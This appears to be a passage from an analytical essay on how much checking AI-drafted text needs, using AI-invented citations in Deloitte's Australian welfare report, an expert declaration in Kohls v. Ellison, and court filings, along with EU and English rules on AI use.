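An officer's memory is a poor substitute for a report he wrote himself. Adams argues on the podcast that people remember what they write better than what they review, and says he has forgotten incidents from his own police career that he never wrote up. Quinn's worst case is an officer who tells a court that AI wrote the report and he only signed it. Axon's chief executive has said that prosecutors fear the same thing.

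An AI draft can also change what people remember. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI-generated report affected 432 participants' memory of a domestic violence incident, which they had read about in an accurate summary. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), by the same team, concludes that errors in such a report can distort memory, and that actively reviewing the report only partly protects people. Officers attend incidents instead of reading about them, so they may be less easily misled. But if the effect holds for them, it weakens the main safeguard, because an officer who checks a draft against her memory may be relying on a memory that the draft has already altered.

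Most of what is at stake in a minor report can come from the small chance that it becomes important later. In an invented example, an error in a minor report costs $200 at the time, but one report in 200 becomes central to a serious case, where the same error costs $500,000. These cases add an average of $2,500 to the cost of an error, so more than 90% of the expected loss comes from a use that nobody could foresee when the officer wrote the report.

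In a misdemeanour case, Ferguson points out, the police report is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees. A murder trial usually has witnesses, forensic evidence and lawyers who examine every document. A misdemeanour defendant has less to lose than someone accused of murder, but an error in the report is more likely to decide the outcome.

A department could ban AI from all reports, as the King County prosecutors in effect did. It could also keep the first draft and the recording for as long as the report itself, though storing that much video is expensive. Adams favours having the officer first write an outline or dictate what she saw and heard. AI would then turn that into prose, and she would edit every sentence. This would record her own observations before the software could influence them, and leave something to check the report against if it mattered years later.

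## Consultants' reports to governments

Governments pay consultants large fees for signed reports on matters that officials haven't studied and may be unable to check. Under the strict stakes rule, nobody should use AI for such a report. But Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, traced the false references in its 2025 report on Australia's welfare system to formatting the citations, a task that sounds harmless.

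### What the Australian government bought

Australians on unemployment benefits must meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs, and can lose payments if they don't. The Targeted Compliance Framework is the system of rules and software that applies these penalties, partly automatically. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the framework, including by comparing its computer code with the legislation. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000 (US$290,000), according to CFO Dive.

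Deloitte's 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, identified software defects and found rules that Deloitte couldn't trace to the law, according to The Guardian's *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* (2025). The subject was sensitive because of "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme under which the government had unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

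### The sources that didn't exist

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte had cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He told the Associated Press (2025) that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret", because he had never heard of it and the title seemed outside her field.

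Rudge alerted the press, and on 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about four of Deloitte's sources. Deloitte proposed replacements the same day. The replacements appear in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (freedom of information).

| What Deloitte had cited | What was wrong | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A book by Crawford on justice in the welfare state | No such book | A chapter on law and machines by Crawford and two colleagues |
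| A book by Crawford on administrative discretion | No such book | A book on executive power that she co-edited |
| An article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from social security | No such article | Her article on the structure of the information commissioner's office, plus an article on regulation by two other academics |
| An article by Terry Carney on automated compliance | Wrong title | The same article with its real title |

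Deloitte had cited the first of these books in six footnotes, each with a different page range, so a reader would naturally have assumed that someone had consulted it.

Five days later, the journalist pointed out that Deloitte had also attributed a false quotation to the judge in Amato v Commonwealth, the 2019 test case on robodebt. According to Deloitte, the judge said that a person's entitlements can't lawfully be "reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". The court's orders contain neither that sentence nor the paragraphs Deloitte cited for it. Deloitte had also misspelt the judge's name and, in three places, given the reference number of an unrelated migration case. Rudge thought this mattered more than the false academic references, because Deloitte was "misstating the law to the Australian government".

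On 1 July, before the report was final, a department official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems in the footnotes, mostly broken links and missing page numbers. After the press enquiries, officials went through all 141 footnotes and marked more than 40 entries for review. Many of the problems were small, such as an outdated year, but in about 20 cases the officials couldn't find the source. Deloitte had credited one speech to "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", a name that seems to combine those of a judge called Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.

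### How a formatting job went wrong

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which is in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. It had used AI to help analyse the computer code, after writing a proposal that covered the risks and getting the employment department's consent. At the end of the project, its staff had also used AI for two "publishing related tasks". They gave it a summary of the Amato case to shorten, and draft citations to complete in the right style using a list of sources they provided. They reviewed the output but missed some of the errors.

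Deloitte and its client had carefully assessed the use that looked risky, and none of the corrections Deloitte later listed concerned it. The two uses that looked trivial led to invented books and errors in the account of a court case. Someone who applies the stakes rule to each task separately could easily make the same mistake, since even the University of Chicago Press lets its authors use AI to format citations. But "completing" a citation means supplying missing names, titles and dates, the kind of arbitrary facts that models invent. Deloitte's in-house tool also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are weak models by current standards.

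Deloitte's explanation fits the error in citing Carney's article, where the journal, year and issue were right and only the title had changed, but it fits the error in citing Adams's badly. If the source list included her article on the information commissioner, it is hard to see how formatting turned it into one about social security in a different journal. Rudge, who was suspicious for a similar reason, told The Guardian that the corrected report replaced single invented references with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims hadn't rested on any particular source.

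### What Deloitte corrected, disclosed and repaid

Deloitte first told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, but the Amato quotation showed that this was wrong. On 8 September, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, complained that Deloitte had told the Department of Finance, but never her own department, that AI had caused the errors. Her letter is in a separate release, the department's *Documents released under FOI*. She also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and it did.

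The department posted a corrected version on Friday 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country, according to the news site Region. Deloitte had removed the invented works and the supposed quotation from the judge, and had added a note about AI. News reports treated the note as an admission, but Deloitte told the department in a letter that the note recorded the agreed use of AI for the technical work. Readers of the corrected report would therefore not learn about the other uses of AI, which had caused the errors.

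Later that month, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By December, the partner responsible was leaving the firm, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and the Department of Finance was asking every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year about the quality of its work. The corrected version also needed correcting, and another version replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

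### Admitted and alleged AI use elsewhere

Deloitte has also admitted using AI for a report, costing nearly C$1.6 million, on the health workforce of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province. Deloitte Canada said that it hadn't written the report with AI but had used AI to support a small number of citations. Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm's AI citation errors* reports that a retired professor listed as a co-author of one cited article said the article was a complete fabrication. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that Deloitte helped the provincial government prepare its response to the newspaper that found the errors.

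*Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026) reports that Andrew Little, the mayor of Wellington, New Zealand, alleged that AI had generated "large chunks" of a NZ$435,000 report on council staffing. The errors included counting some staff twice and overstating expenses by $21.5 million. People often make mistakes like these in spreadsheets, so they are weak evidence of AI use. An invented book is much stronger evidence, because an analyst may get a title wrong but will rarely make up a book and cite six sets of pages from it.

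Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund in October 2026 over a university report that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

KPMG, another Big Four firm, withdrew one of its own reports on the use of AI in business. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, reports that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had checked the report's 45 citations and found fabrications that it blamed on AI. GPTZero benefits from such discoveries, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists. No government had paid for the report, so less depended on it than on a welfare review, which may be why it stayed online for about eight months.

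These cases don't show how common the problem is. Rudge caught the Australian errors because he happened to know Crawford's work. If a consultant cites an invented study on a subject with few specialists, the error may go unnoticed.

### A health report by the US government

Governments also publish false references of their own. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

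The best-known American example is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited didn't seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the health department said it had corrected minor errors without changing the substance.

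Officials didn't confirm that anyone had used AI, but The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that ChatGPT attaches to its sources. Somebody very likely used ChatGPT to find references, but the marker doesn't show who, or whether AI wrote any of the text.

### Whether the findings stand

The American health department and Deloitte's Australian and Canadian firms all defended their reports by saying that the citations were wrong but the findings stand. Sometimes this is right. If Deloitte's analysts compared the Australian software with the legislation and found a mismatch, the mismatch exists whether or not the book on welfare attributed to Crawford does.

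The defence is much weaker for claims that depended on the false sources. A citation in an expert report shows readers where to check a claim, implies that the writer has consulted the source, and gives the claim some of the source's authority. A false citation misleads readers in all three ways. The claim may still be true, but readers have lost the reason they were given for believing it.

The invented quotation is a good example because it is close to the real reason robodebt was unlawful, but no judge said it. The orders in Amato were consent orders, meaning the two sides had agreed on the result, so an official who wanted to know how far the ruling extended could have been badly misled by what looked like a judge's general statement of the law.

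A false citation can also reduce trust in claims it has nothing to do with. Suppose, hypothetically, that a department thinks there is an 80% chance that a careful team wrote a report and a 20% chance that a careless one did. The careful team's claims are right 95% of the time and the careless team's 70%, so the department can be 90% confident in a claim it hasn't checked. Invented sources appear in 1% of careful teams' reports and 50% of careless teams' reports. If the department finds one, the chance that the team was careful falls from 80% to about 7%, and its confidence in every other unchecked claim falls from 90% to about 72%.

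Deloitte could reply that AI formatting would have damaged a careful team's citations too. If invented sources got into 20% of careful teams' reports, the department's confidence would fall only to about 85%. So the defence depends heavily on whether the sources were sound before AI formatted them, and the replacement for Adams's article suggests that some were not.

It also matters who says the findings stand. In Australia, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review that reached this conclusion, and Deloitte had already been wrong about the extent of the errors. Rudge is more convincing because he had criticised the report. He told The Guardian he hesitated to call all of it illegitimate, since its conclusions agreed with plenty of other evidence. But that evidence existed without the report, and the department had paid A$440,000 for an independent review.

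### What it means to vouch for a report

A client who commissions a report is paying for true statements from someone who has grounds for the advice and will answer for it if it turns out to be wrong. In "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that a photograph gives us only evidence, whereas a person who tells us something takes responsibility for its truth. Rishniw made a similar point when she wrote to Deloitte that her department had expected expert advice "underpinned by clear evidence".

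An expert can fail this standard without using AI. Suppose an economist writes every word of a report herself but takes half of her references from other people's footnotes without reading the sources, so she doesn't know whether they support her. Rudge accused Deloitte of the same thing when he said that it had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", and the habit is much older than chatbots. Jergas and Baethge (2015) reviewed studies of medical journals and found that about a quarter of the citations examined misreported their source, roughly half of them seriously. The economist may do less damage than a chatbot because her sources exist, but she is still vouching for things she doesn't know.

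Suppose a second economist has AI write the first draft, then checks every claim in it against the sources. She has grounds for each claim and can defend it if the client asks. Consulting firms have always worked much like this, with junior staff drafting reports that a partner signs. If the first economist meets the client's standard when she is careful, the second seems to meet it too.

However, the second economist could check every claim, confirm 200 true sentences, and still miss a study that contradicts them because the AI never mentioned it. Deciding what to include is a large part of expert advice, as it is in a doctor's reply or a caseworker's summary. To vouch for the whole report, she also has to know the subject well enough to notice what is missing and judge whether the conclusion follows. A partner can ask a junior analyst, who remembers doing the work, what he left out and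 why. A chatbot will also answer that question, but its answer may be no more reliable than the draft.

Checking the footnotes need not be expensive. If it takes ten minutes to find a source and confirm that it supports the claim, 141 footnotes take about 24 hours. At A$300 an hour, that would have cost Deloitte around A$7,000, less than a tenth of what it repaid. The checking that the graded stakes rule requires is therefore affordable for a report at this price, and the footnotes would have needed it even if AI had been banned.

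A client may also object to AI because she agreed to a fee expecting people to do the work, or because she doesn't want her data in the tool. After the Australian report, Senator Deborah O'Neill advised anyone hiring consulting firms to ask exactly who would be doing the work. These are good reasons for a consultant to disclose her use of AI, but disclosure doesn't ensure that she has grounds for her advice.

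Vouching for advice also means answering for it, and firms can avoid that with a disclaimer. According to Cross, Deloitte said in its Wellington report that the assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on the report for decision-making. Deloitte hadn't offered the council a refund. Some of that caution may be reasonable in an early estimate, but a council that pays NZ$435,000 for staffing advice presumably wants to use it to make decisions. With a disclaimer that broad, Deloitte vouched for very little of the report, whether or not AI wrote large parts of it.

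## Court filings and expert declarations

An expert witness has to vouch for her report, whereas a consultant can tell a client not to rely on hers. In American federal courts, experts often give written evidence in a declaration signed under penalty of perjury, so these declarations seem to be among the texts least suitable for delegating to AI.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a maker of political parody videos and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) to influence elections. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with declarations from two professors. One was Jeff Hancock, who directs the Stanford laboratory that helped run the survey on workslop. His declaration, filed on 1 November 2024, cited two articles that don't exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

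### How the false citations got in

Hancock had written his points as a list and asked GPT-4o to turn them into a short paragraph, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024). He had typed "[cite]" wherever he needed to add a reference later. GPT-4o replaced these reminders with invented references, and he didn't notice. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) adds that one of these references should have pointed to an article Hancock had written himself.

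Hancock delegated fairly little to the software. He supplied the points, agreed with them and knew the subject very well. He had even left a blank that would have been hard to miss, but the software filled it in.

He had also delegated some of the research. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024) quotes him as saying that he used GPT-4o to summarise articles and was already familiar with "many" of them. The institute represented the people challenging the law, so it had reason to make his methods sound careless, but "many" suggests that he hadn't read some of the articles.

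Judge Laura Provinzino was particularly troubled that Hancock normally uses software to check references in his academic articles but hadn't done so for this declaration. She wrote that one would expect more care with a document signed under penalty of perjury. The graded stakes rule also assumes that writers take more care when the stakes are higher. Hancock may have taken less care because his routine for journal articles includes the software, and he has no such routine for the occasional court declaration. If so, a writer's habits can matter more than how important the writer thinks a text is.

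### Why the judge refused a corrected version

After the other side pointed out the errors, Ellison asked to file a new version with real references. Provinzino refused on 10 January 2025. She excluded the whole declaration, so there was no need to consider a corrected version. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion*, she accepted that Hancock was qualified and hadn't meant to deceive anyone, and she didn't fault him for using AI in his research. But she held that citing fake sources under penalty of perjury "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if his points were right.

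Lawyers who cite invented cases sometimes still win. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such incidents, told AFP that this happens when they were "right on the merits" (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). A judge can look up the law herself and find that the lawyer's argument holds. She can't do that with an expert's opinion, because she needs the expert to tell her things she doesn't know, so if she doubts how he reached his opinion, new references don't remove the doubt.

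One of the new references was also questionable. Hancock had claimed that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text, because videos engage several senses at once. His corrected declaration cited his own editorial as support. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the editorial says that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, though it speculates that deepfakes could have a greater impact. Provinzino didn't rule on this, but it is a good reason to be wary of sources an author finds after making a claim.

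Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration but kept the other professor's. On the same day, she still ruled for Ellison, refusing to block the law while the case continued. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that an appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026.

Judges have treated smaller errors more leniently. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, one of Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format a reference in an employee's expert declaration. The article was real, but Claude gave it the wrong title and authors. In 2025 the judge struck out one paragraph of the declaration and kept the rest. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) concludes from such cases that more serious lapses bring heavier penalties.

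A federal court in Washington State went further in 2026 and excluded one expert's report as inherently unreliable. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted she had helped prepare her experts' reports and that the false citations in them came from two AI tools. She said she hadn't understood how to use the tools, and the experts apparently hadn't checked the citations either. It is unclear how much of the excluded report was the expert's own work, whereas Hancock could at least explain and defend his opinion.

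### Lawyers who cited cases that don't exist

The best-known case involving lawyers is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that it had made up. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith mainly because they had misled the court after it questioned the decisions.

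In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a homeless man wanted his council to house him while it reviewed his application, and his barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, but the court thought she had either used it or cited fake cases deliberately. In the other case, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research his own client had done with AI. The court applied the same duty to both claims and referred lawyers in both cases to their professional regulators.

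Some lawyers may not realise they are delegating work to AI. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. According to an excerpt in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. An office policy on AI drafting might not have helped, because nobody had asked AI to draft anything.

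### What the count of cases can show

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The quarterly number seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models. He also thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered".

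Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over about six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the added cases date from after 17 May, and the rest are older ones that Charlotin found late. He will probably add more cases from recent months too, but that may not reverse the trend.

The database also records only cases in which a court noticed a problem and wrote about it. Nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed, or how many people used AI without any trouble. Invented cases are the easiest errors to detect. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests that Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions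 that other courts had set aside. A brief with these faults can look like the work of a mediocre lawyer, so it may never enter the database.

People without lawyers account for most of the recorded cases. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his 100 British entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers. He includes suspected cases and warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors, since nobody has counted how often each group uses AI.

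Penalties for American lawyers are usually modest. Where Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median was $3,000, although the largest was over $110,000. Courts have paid close attention to how lawyers acted after an error was noticed. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and said it would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the penalty might have been lighter if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the errors.

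### A duty to check everything

American lawyers had to verify their filings long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing is personally responsible for it. Provinzino reminded Ellison's lawyers that they can't delegate this responsibility, and suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

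Some American courts require filers to disclose their use of AI, regardless of how much the case is worth. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by an official body that advises on the courts of England and Wales, gives several examples. Federal courts in northern Texas require a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. One magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires filers, including people without lawyers, to name the tool, identify the generated passages and certify that they have checked every citation.

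By late 2026 American courts still hadn't agreed on whether they need special rules for AI. The appeals court in *Fletcher* had considered and rejected a certification rule for its whole region. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That rule also covers mistakes people make without AI.

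### Checking in proportion to the tool and the task

The American Bar Association took a more flexible approach in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its ethical guidance on generative AI, which says that the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts need not reread every contract the tool summarises. However, the opinion still tells lawyers to review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court.

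This differs from the graded stakes rule because the amount of checking depends mainly on how likely the tool is to make a mistake at a particular job (*p* in the earlier formula), not on how much harm the mistake would do. That makes sense for a pile of contracts, where a lawyer can estimate *p* by testing a sample.

Lawyers can easily underestimate *p* if they judge a tool by its reputation. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools built for lawyers, even though these tools look up real legal documents before answering. The products have probably improved since then. But in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using a tool from Westlaw, one of the best-known legal research services, and the court warned that the risk remains even with trusted providers.

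Opinion 512 is advice, and courts don't have to accept following it as an excuse. A lawyer who has good reason to trust a tool may have acted competently under the opinion and still face a penalty if a judge finds a fake case in her brief.

### Limits by type of document

England may instead adopt rules that depend on the type of document. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council proposed that statements of case, which set out each side's claim or defence, should need no declaration about AI as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that the council proposed the same for skeleton arguments, the written outlines of a lawyer's case.

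It was much stricter about evidence. For trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that they hadn't used AI. Law firm Hill Dickinson's summary, *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026), explains that AI should not generate, edit or even rephrase any part of such a statement. New South Wales already requires witness statements to say that AI wasn't used to generate their content.

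Such rules don't sort documents by how much harm an error could do. A false precedent in a skeleton argument can decide a case worth millions, but the other side's lawyers and the judge can look it up. A witness statement should contain what the witness remembers, in her own words. A tenant might say, "I think the damp started around Christmas, but I'd been away." AI could tidy this into "Damp was present from December." Nobody can look up how sure she was, and she may not notice the change when she signs.

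An expert report falls between these two. A reader can check its references, as Kohls's lawyers did with Hancock's, but the court also wants the expert's own judgement. A ban on all AI in expert reports would be hard to justify, since experts may use AI to analyse data. Disclosing its use at least lets the other side ask about it in court.

The Council published its final report in late October 2026. It recommends that any use of AI to prepare witness statements and expert reports be declared to the court, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the Council wants a new practice direction, a set of detailed rules that supplements the main rules. These are recommendations, so in late 2026 English lawyers still mainly answer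 for AI errors under their existing duties not to mislead the court.

### Why a small claim is no excuse

Suppose a landlord's lawyer cites an invented appeal decision in a dispute over an £800 deposit. Little money is at stake, but the lawyer has still told a judge about a ruling that no court made. On this view, some duties don't vary with the stakes. A lawyer must tell the judge the truth, whether the claim is for £800 or £89 million, because the judge is entitled to rely on what the lawyer says.

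The way courts work also supports requiring lawyers to verify their citations whatever a case is worth. A judge with a long list of small claims can't look up every authority, so she relies on the lawyers. If they verified citations only in valuable cases, she couldn't trust the citations in the others. Those are also the cases in which the opponent is least likely to have a lawyer who might notice a bad citation.

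A false citation can even get into a judgment. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, and it relied on two cases that didn't exist. The wife had to appeal to get it overturned.

However, most of these errors are innocent, and a duty not to lie doesn't forbid innocent mistakes. The fixed duty therefore has to be a duty to check. Rule 11 requires only an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances", so the amount of checking it requires seems to vary, but some checks are so quick that skipping them is never reasonable. For example, Hicks's organisation, the nonprofit Free Law Project, offers a free tool that shows whether an American case exists. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, and how much further research a lawyer should do can reasonably depend on what the lawsuit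 is worth.

A defender of the stakes rule could accept most of the fixed duty, since a one-minute check is usually worthwhile even when little is at stake. The two rules lead to different results when AI becomes very reliable. Suppose a tool invents only one citation in 10,000 and an error would cost the £800 in dispute. The expected loss from not checking is 8p, while a minute of a lawyer's time at £200 an hour costs £3.33. The check costs more than it is expected to save, but the fixed duty still requires it.

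The defender can reply that the loss is larger than £800 because a false citation also damages trust in the courts. AFP reports that Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that invented opinions harm the judges falsely named as having written them and waste the time and money of the court and the other side. That is a good reply, but a fake case in any filing can cause those harms. If they are enough to make the stakes high, all court filings are high-stakes and the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

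### People who have no lawyer

The fixed duty is harder to defend for people who can't afford a lawyer. A tenant facing eviction has a lot to lose, so the strict stakes rule would forbid her to use AI. But she may have nobody else to ask, and without AI she could miss a good defence, or file nothing and lose automatically. As with the expert report in the earlier formula, high stakes can be a reason to use AI if the person would do worse without it.

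English judges have accepted part of this argument. Their official guidance, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, says that a chatbot may be some people's only source of advice, and that these people can rarely verify its answers. The Council considers it undesirable to discourage AI use that could improve access to justice. It also points out that people without lawyers have always made legal mistakes, and that judges know they can't rely on these people as they would on a lawyer.

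But AI can also hurt the person it is supposed to help. In 2023 a Maine court dismissed a complaint from a man without a lawyer who had cited two invented cases, and ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri court dismissed a man's appeal over multiple invented citations. A chatbot's confident answers may also encourage someone to pursue a hopeless claim. The opponent, who may be no richer, has to spend time or money answering arguments based on cases that don't exist.

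Nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh these harms. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review which found that justice systems measure whether AI makes them more efficient but not whether it helps people with their legal problems. Charlotin's database can't settle this either, because it wouldn't include a tenant who used AI to find a valid defence and kept her home.

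Courts could require honesty from everyone but expect less checking from people with no legal training. The English guidance does something like this by telling judges to ask what checks a person has made and remind her that she is responsible for what she submits. In its interim report, the Council also considered making people without lawyers declare their use of AI, but noted that some would ignore the requirement. The final report covers them too, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026).

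A court could also run every citation in a new filing through a checking tool and tell the filer which cases it couldn't find before anyone has to respond to them. This would catch invented cases but not real ones that the chatbot misdescribed. In many small disputes, the tenant doesn't need to cite any cases. She could have AI put her repair requests, rent payments and photographs in order, check the result against her own records, and let the judge apply the law.

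## Laws and company policies that draw the line by risk

Legislators and AI companies have to write their rules in advance, for millions of texts they will never see, so they rely on categories. Most of these rules treat a decision about benefits as high-risk, whether the applicant stands to lose $20 or her whole income. A judge, by contrast, can decide after a mistake whether a lawyer checked a particular filing carefully enough.

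Suppose a benefits officer has AI summarise a woman's file and, as in the caseworker's example, the summary wrongly says that she resigned. The officer refuses her claim for unemployment benefit and has AI write the decision letter. Several of the rules treat the summary and the letter differently, even though both concern the same claim.

### Text published to inform the public

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. Under that article, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. Disclosure isn't required if the text has been through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

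The European Commission (2026) explained these terms in its July guidelines. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Examples include a weather service's storm warning on social media and a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council. Private correspondence doesn't count, even if it is professional, nor does a consultant's compliance advice to a client. The officer's summary and letter are therefore both outside Article 50(4).

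A European version of Deloitte's welfare report would probably fall outside the rule as advice to a client, but come under it once a ministry put it online. This part of the Act depends on a text's subject and reach, so an unreviewed AI article about the council's parking charges might need a label even though a letter that ends one person's income does not.

Under the European Commission's standard for human review, the reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by a second AI isn't enough. If someone then uses AI to make substantive changes to the approved text, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. Breaking the rule can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

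### High-risk systems and the exemption for minor tasks

Article 6 of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems rather than texts. An annex lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including assessing who is eligible for public benefits. An authority that uses such a system will have to assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants that the system is being used.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

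- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets.

The law firm Freshfields cites turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble lists polishing the professional tone of an already drafted document as an example of improving finished work. A caseworker who summarises the file herself and has AI correct her grammar fits that description well.

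The officer's AI summary is harder to classify. A supplier could call it preparatory because it comes before the assessment, but a summary that misreports a layoff as a resignation may decide the claim. Enzai, an AI compliance vendor, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, suppliers should read the exception narrowly because it limits rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act required final guidelines by 2 February 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, they were still a draft in July, and the Commission promised to finalise them by the end of the year.

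The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

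The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision as the reason. The amendment also shortens the entry that suppliers of exempt systems must make in an EU database. Suppliers must still write down why they think a system is exempt and show this assessment to authorities on request.

### Canada's rule for anything that informs a decision

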